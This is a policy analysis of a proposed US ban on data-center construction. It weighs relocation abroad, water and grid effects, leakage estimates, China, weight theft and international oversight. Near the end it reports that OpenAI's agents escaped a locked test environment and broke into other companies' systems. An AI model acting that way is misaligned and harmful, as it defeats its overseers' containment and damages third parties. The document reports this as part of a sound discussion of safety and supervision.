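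*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) argues that data centers strain particular communities and their utilities more than a nation's total water supply. Most of the data centers in the Mexican state of Querétaro are in two neighboring municipalities, Colón and El Marqués. One Colón resident with unreliable taps has to fill jerry cans at a landlord's house, according to Agência Pública's *Data centers hide behind NDAs and secrets to settle in Latin America* (2025). A liter taken there does more damage than one taken beside Lake Michigan, so moving a data center to Querétaro could worsen water shortages even if the new site used less water.

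### What a ban would do for American communities

If a ban pushed data centers abroad, US communities would still get nearly all of its local benefits. A data center in Finland does not compete for power in Maryland, make noise in Virginia or run turbines near Memphis.

A national ban might lower electricity bills fairly soon. PJM, a grid operator, holds auctions that set what power companies earn for promising to have plants ready in future years, and customers pay for this through their bills. Joseph Bowring, the head of PJM's independent market monitor, found that recent auctions were not competitive, in significant part because of forecast demand from data centers, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*. Since forecasts help set auction prices, a ban could lower them at the next auction, long before any of the blocked data centers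 would have opened.

A ban would do less for people who already live near a data center, because existing sites could keep operating, along with any gas turbines already running there. A shortage of compute would also give owners a reason to run these sites harder. Around Memphis, residents who already faced an unusually high risk of cancer feared that xAI's gas turbines would make their air worse, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

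Some environmentalists would rather keep data centers at home under strict rules. *Should we be data center YIMBYs?* (2026), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, argues that developers in a hurry will accept tough conditions, and that states should use this leverage instead of letting projects move a few hundred miles and avoid regulation. The same argument applies between countries. A data center in Ohio that pays for its own clean power and uses little water would do less harm than one that moves to India and runs on coal. But Congress would have to write and enforce those rules while companies continued to build.

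### Moving the harm to other people

Ramachandran and Sabhikhi, who support local campaigns against data centers, argue in *No Data Centers in Anyone's Backyard* (2026) that blocking American sites means "little for the planet" if the projects simply move to poorer countries. They believe relocation shifts the harm to people who cannot object as safely.

Their strongest evidence comes from Google's planned campus in Visakhapatnam, India. Officials refused a request for the agreement between the government and the companies. Police asked the social network X to restrict a post with a petition against the project, and an investigation into the land deals became unavailable on Instagram in India. The project's backers promised 188,000 jobs, but journalists found the real number was 1,225. In northeastern Brazil, seven Anacé people are in a government protection program because they opposed TikTok's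 data center, and some have received death threats.

These cases show how badly relocation could harm people near a new site, though companies planned both projects without a US ban. Ramachandran and Sabhikhi go too far in saying that none of the harms change when a data center moves from Virginia to Visakhapatnam. India's dirtier grid would increase carbon emissions, and the local damage depends on the water supply, who lives nearby and the type of power plant.

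The objection applies less to Canada and Finland, where residents can vote, sue and protest, and many displaced companies would go first. It applies most to the Gulf, India and parts of Latin America. Their governments may welcome American companies, but that is little evidence that the people living near a site agree. In the UAE, residents who dislike a data center have hardly any way to stop it.

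One reply from campaigners for a ban is that it could be temporary. The AI Now Institute supports a time-limited national moratorium, which would give states and utility regulators time to write protections that apply everywhere. More than 200 environmental groups have called for a halt until such rules exist. Companies are more likely to wait out a short halt than to move, but this reply applies poorly to the Moratorium Act, which has no end date.

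Another reply is that keeping construction in the United States is also unfair, because developers already choose places where people have little political power. Honor the Earth, the Indigenous Environmental Network and the No Data Centers on Native Land Coalition want a three-year moratorium on tribal lands. The possibility that a family in India would otherwise breathe turbine exhaust does not justify exposing a family in Memphis to it.

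Ramachandran and Sabhikhi want American campaigners to keep opposing data centers, but also to ask whether a project they defeat is likely to move abroad and to work with people in the places where it might go. Groups in Canada and Latin America already oppose projects there. International campaigns can raise standards, but Ramachandran and Sabhikhi concede that past improvements at American companies overseas took enormous effort and often came only after disasters, such as the Rana Plaza factory collapse in Bangladesh.

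The Moratorium Act's export ban would prevent much of the relocation, but it would also hurt poorer countries that want their own data centers. Kenya's grid emits about 95 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour, a quarter of the American average, and Syed and colleagues consider small data centers running on its renewable power a relatively low-impact way for the country to gain its own computing. Under the export ban, Kenya could not buy the chips for them unless it passed laws similar to ones Congress has not passed.

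## What would relocation do to the safety case for a ban?

How moving a data center abroad affects safety depends on who uses the chips and whether anyone can check what they are doing. An American lab that moved a gigawatt of computing capacity from Texas to Alberta would probably build much the same models as before. But a ban could make AI more dangerous if that capacity went to a less careful developer instead, or if a spy copied a model from the new site.

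### What supporters hope a ban would do

Sanders's office says the Moratorium Act would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up." In its findings, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez also quote people with graver fears, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out." They also cite a March 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 people asked labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

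A ban might address these fears by slowing frontier AI, giving governments time to write rules, or keeping development where officials can supervise it. Relocation would affect each aim differently.

Slowing AI depends mostly on how much compute the world adds, so every relocated data center undoes part of the effect.

Relocation would at first do less to undermine the goal of gaining time, because even in the UAE a newly approved site would take almost two years to open. But American labs could keep their training growing at its usual pace for up to 13 months by moving other work off their American chips, so frontier training would slow mainly from the second year. A ban also gives companies a reason to accept the rules that would end it, though a lab with large foreign sites would have less reason to accept them.

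Relocation could most easily defeat the aim of supervision, because a single foreign site can hold a copy of a lab's best model. Even in the US, the bill would provide little supervision of AI at first. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and inspect data centers, but the required quarterly reports would cover matters such as water, noise, emissions and wages, not which models operators train. Federal review of AI products would start only after Congress passed the further laws the bill calls for.

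### Who gets the relocated chips

Some of the blocked compute would move abroad with the American companies that had planned to use it. Some chips would go to foreign developers instead, and some capacity would never be built anywhere. The leakage rate shows only how much would never be built.

Suppose that without a ban the world would add 100 units of compute in a year, 72 of them in the United States, in line with the customs data. With a ban and a leakage rate of 50 percent, builders abroad add 36 extra units, and the world adds 64 instead of 100. Who controls those 64 depends on who gets the 36:

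| Who uses the 36 relocated units | American companies' share of all new compute | Change in foreign developers' new compute |
|---|---|---|
| American companies | 56% | none |
| Half American, half foreign | 28% | up 64% |
| Foreign developers | 0% | up 129% |

The example assumes that American companies would have used all 72 domestic units and none of the 28 abroad. But they already use some foreign capacity, so their real shares would be higher in every row.

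If American companies got all of the relocated compute, the same labs would do the same work under American law, but less of it. If foreign developers got it all, their new compute would more than double. Most of them would use it for ordinary purposes, such as running a bank's chatbot or recommending products in an online store. But some of it would go to companies that want to build rival frontier models, and the rules Congress was writing might not apply to them.

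At first, American companies would probably get most of the relocated capacity. They are short of compute, can outbid most other buyers, and can already send chips to Canada, Finland and India without a license. A tax on American companies' foreign data centers, like the one Trump has threatened, would unintentionally leave more of the chips to foreign developers unless the government also restricted exports. That could be worse for safety than letting American labs build abroad.

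### How far a leaky ban would set AI back

A ban with 50 percent leakage would still reduce the amount of compute the world adds each year by about a third, to 64 percent of what was planned. But yearly additions have been growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the ban would delay them by about half a year (2.5^*t* = 1 ÷ 0.64, where *t* is the delay in years).

With no leakage, the same calculation gives a delay of 17 months. The delay falls to 10 months with 25 percent leakage and to less than 3 months with 75 percent. The earlier leakage estimate of 13 to 35 percent for the first four years of a ban implies a delay of roughly 8 to 13 months.

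A longer ban would not necessarily cause a longer delay. If the leakage rate stayed the same and construction abroad kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would remain the same number of months behind where it would have been without the ban. The delay would grow only if foreign builders ran short of power or equipment and fell behind that pace. It would shrink if leakage rose as new foreign sites opened.

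Labs can also improve AI without adding chips, through better training methods, better software around the model and better instructions for it. A construction ban would not directly restrict these improvements, although testing them takes computing power.

Compute would matter more if AI systems did most AI research. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* considers a future in which AI systems design their own successors. The pace of progress would then depend on available compute and on how quickly the systems found more efficient methods. A supporter who expects that future has a stronger reason to want a ban, because fewer chips would slow self-improvement.

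Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also seen some benefit in scarcity. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti (January 2026) reported that shortages of parts such as fast memory were holding AI back, and quoted Hassabis as saying, "It may be a good thing that it's not as fast." But a memory shortage slows labs in every country, while an American ban would slow American labs first.

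### When the part that moves does more harm

The break-even rule for carbon also applies to safety. Let *R* be the risk from a unit of compute in the United States and *Q* the risk from a unit abroad. A ban raises total risk if the leakage rate is higher than *R* ÷ *Q*. At 50 percent leakage, a ban would raise total risk only if compute abroad were more than twice as dangerous as compute at home. At 35 percent, it would have to be about three times as dangerous, and at 13 percent, about eight times.

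Nobody can measure *R* or *Q*, but the rule shows how large the difference would have to be. A threefold difference is hard to believe for an American lab that moves to Canada and keeps its staff and safety practices, but quite possible for a developer that does no safety testing.

The rule fails when risk doesn't rise in proportion to compute, and theft is the clearest case. Someone who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. A lab that put its best model at one small foreign site would take on most of the added risk of theft, even if 95 percent of its compute stayed at home. A ban could therefore be harmful even at a low leakage rate if the most sensitive models were among the first work to move.

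### The argument that a halt would backfire

Opponents of a pause made the relocation argument in 2023, soon after the open letter. They expected any realistic pause to leave out some countries, and research to move to the ones with looser rules. The researchers least worried about safety would be the first to go, or would stay at home and use foreign chips remotely. Governments outside the pause would court them. As those countries caught up, political pressure would build to end the pause quickly. Labs would then have much better chips than when it began, so AI could improve suddenly.

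These critics were thinking of a ban on training or research, and parts of their argument apply less to a ban on construction. Researchers could keep working in San Francisco, so they would have little reason to leave the country or work illegally. The jump when the ban ended would also be smaller, because a new American site takes about two years to open. But if the law had also stopped companies from replacing old chips at existing sites, they could install several years' worth of improvements there within months of its repeal.

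Most opponents now talk about China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and officials fear that slowing down alone would give up the lead to China, whose open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) are closing the gap. Trump makes a similar argument, as do Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

China would gain from an American ban by continuing to build data centers while the United States stopped, but very little of that gain would come from data centers moving there. China is short of chips, not sites, so it would probably build about as much with a ban as without one.

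Judging by the customs data, the United States had about seven times as much AI compute as China at the end of 2025. If the American total stopped growing, China would catch up in a little over two years if its own total grew 2.5-fold a year, or in almost three if it only doubled each year.

China could hardly sustain either pace on Huawei's small output, so a lot would depend on what Washington let Nvidia sell. A construction ban would take away Nvidia's largest market, giving it a strong reason to press for licenses to sell the leftover chips to China. If officials approved more licenses as a result, that would help China far more than any data center moving to Finland would.

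A lead in compute may also overstate the lead in AI. Chinese labs have come close to the best American models with far fewer chips. Some of that progress probably comes from studying what American labs release, so they would probably have less to learn from if American labs slowed down. It is hard to know how much of their progress would continue if American labs stopped.

### What Hassabis and Amodei said

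The two lab leaders whose conditional support for slowing down appears in the bill's findings have both said that they worry about exactly this.

Hassabis made the remark at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company in the world were willing to join one. "I think so," he answered. According to Robert Wright's newsletter account, reproduced in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he then said that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees," at least on minimum standards. The bill's sponsors mention his condition but not this sentence, which comes close to rejecting a national ban. Wright also points out that the promise was easy to make, because nobody expects all of Google's rivals to agree soon.

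Sanders's office dates the similar statement by Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to February 2026. About a year earlier, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that one argument against American AI laws was "absolutely correct", namely that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself. He was discussing laws to measure and perhaps restrict the dangers of AI, but the same reasoning applies to a ban on data centers.

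Anthropic has since written that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It warns that a slowdown that only lets "the least cautious actors" catch up could make everyone less safe.

A ban would cost Google and Anthropic a lot of money, so their leaders' doubts about acting alone also serve their companies' interests. But many of their employees share those doubts. Axios reported that by the end of July, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They want Washington to back an international system that could slow AI, and say that competition is too intense for any lab to slow down alone.

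### Replies from supporters of a ban

A national ban would solve part of the problem that the petition describes. Anthropic concedes, and the national security law site Lawfare agrees, that a lab pausing alone would only hand the lead to a rival. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are all American, so Congress could stop all five from building at home on the same day. An act of Congress would also avoid the antitrust problem that an agreement among the labs might create. A ban would still leave out the Chinese labs, and it would favor labs that had already secured foreign sites.

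Supporters can also argue that if China needs at least two years to catch up in compute, the United States could halt construction for one year and still be ahead. This is a good argument for a short ban, but the Moratorium Act has no end date. A one-year ban also might slow frontier training very little, since labs could reassign their American chips to it.

The strongest reply is that the US government can decide who receives American chips, and that American labs must follow US law wherever their computers are. If Congress required safety testing before release, a lab that trained its model in Norway would still have to comply to sell it in the United States. Relocation by American labs therefore threatens supervision much less than the growth of foreign labs does.

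Finally, supporters hope that an American halt would be the first step toward an international agreement. Anthropic says such an agreement would be difficult because well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, verify that the others had stopped, and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever kept going in secret could take the lead. Countries have built ways to verify treaties before, as with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but Anthropic thinks the world doesn't have decades to do it again.

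A limit on construction would be easier to verify than a pause in training, because a new gigawatt campus is hard to hide. But it would leave a large gap, since a country could comply and still train bigger models at its existing sites. Even so, governments could begin checking construction now.

It is less clear whether going first would help. A government that has already stopped building can show that it is serious and ask others to do the same, but it can no longer offer to stop in exchange for something. China would benefit from an American halt without signing anything. Washington could threaten to start building again, but carrying out that threat would take about two years. Its control over chips would be a better bargaining tool if used to reward countries that joined.

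### The added risks of foreign sites

Some of the work that moved abroad would be riskier because of its location. In its August 2026 paper on overseas data centers, Brookings divides the risks into theft and sabotage, the legal powers of host governments, long-term dependence, and physical attack. The paper sets out questions for nine months of further research and does not estimate how likely these harms are. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funds the project, and Google builds data centers in the United States and abroad.

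Theft matters most for the safety case, because anyone who steals a frontier model's weights could remove its safeguards and use it unsupervised. Brookings also worries about sabotage, and about intruders who might secretly watch or manipulate an AI system without stealing it.

American sites are not safe either. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, finds in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that AI data centers are not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. It expects many new ones to go up outside the West because of limits on energy and permits, and considers those especially vulnerable. A ban would push more of them there and push companies to build in a hurry, although security features are cheaper to build in from the start than to add later. The size of a frontier model's weights helps defenders, because copying terabytes out of a building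 unnoticed is harder than stealing an idea.

Companies that could not wait for a site of their own would rent space in shared buildings, where other tenants may pose a security risk. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, write that more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers rent space to several companies at once, and that these buildings hold about a fifth of global computing capacity. American and Chinese companies sometimes lease space in the same building, and owners rarely reveal who their other tenants are. Empty space is so scarce that companies take what they can find, and a ban would make it scarcer.

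Shah and Feldman describe no case in which a spy stole a model through a shared building, so the size of this risk is unknown. It is probably smaller for frontier training, which needs whole buildings or campuses, than for inference in rented halls. But inference would move abroad first, and moving it would be safer if labs sent only models they had already released.

Few American rules would require a lab to take that care. The Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers who train AI models. The AI Diffusion Rule specified how data centers had to protect model weights. Both efforts are now effectively dead, according to Shah and Feldman.

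A host government can demand data or changes in how a site runs. This is less of a worry in Finland than in the UAE, whose national security adviser controls the AI company G42.

American dependence on host countries would grow more slowly. Brookings warns that if much of American AI ran abroad, host governments could use this as leverage in diplomatic disputes, and the United States might feel obliged to defend them, as it may with Taiwan because of its chip factories. A construction ban would make this worse because American companies could no longer answer a host's unreasonable demands by threatening to build in Texas instead, and other host countries might have no capacity left.

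The risk of physical attack is mainly in the Gulf, where Iran has struck Amazon's data centers. Underground halls and air defenses are expensive and might not stop a long campaign of cheap drones, and no agreement with a host government can guarantee a data center's safety. This risk matters least for AI safety as most supporters of the ban understand it, because destroying a data center slows AI down and does not release a dangerous model. However, an attack during a crisis could make the crisis worse.

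### Could host governments inspect the sites or require tests?

A host government can inspect data centers on its own territory. American officials would need its permission, so the Energy Secretary's inspection powers in the Moratorium Act would be of little use abroad. Inspectors could enforce a limit on size by counting the chips and measuring the power they draw. They would need the lab's cooperation to find out whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

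Inspection also carries a security risk, because a government that can examine a training run may be able to copy the model. Inspection powers might therefore make a site in the Gulf less secure, even though they would make one in Canada easier to supervise.

Officials in London or Ottawa can test a model over a network wherever its chips are, as long as the lab agrees or the law requires it to. Rules about where companies may sell a model therefore survive relocation better than rules about where they may train it. The European Union's AI Act already largely works this way. It covers models that companies offer in Europe, wherever they trained them.

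In July, Hassabis proposed an American standards body along the same lines in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Labs would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every model, foreign or American, would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. This goes further than his remark at Davos because the United States could begin before the whole world agreed, though it would begin with tests rather than a halt to construction.

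Tests before release would miss dangers that appear earlier in development. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies' systems, according to Axios. OpenAI paused its training in response. If the test had run on rented chips in another country, the host government would have had authority over the machines and the US government over the company, so they would have had to cooperate to find out what happened.

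Other proposals would involve the host countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants an American-led international body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries and companies. It would use access to frontier models and markets as leverage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and critics fear that the largest companies would shape its rules in their own favor. AI executives also asked the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, to share oversight with them through common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges governments to accept but to give themselves and civil society a role. Among the possible host countries, Canada belongs to the G7, but the UAE, India and Norway do not.

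A ban would give host governments more power to set conditions such as model testing, because American companies would be competing for the few sites with available electricity. So far, governments have used their bargaining power for other purposes. Alberta, for example, has asked developers to bring their own power plants but not to submit their models for testing. A government that asked for much more might lose projects to its neighbor.

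Washington could make the same conditions apply everywhere by attaching them to the chips. A foreign site would get American hardware only if it met a security standard and accepted inspections. IAPS notes that there is not yet a security standard written specifically for AI data centers. The government would also have to bring back licensing for its closest partners.
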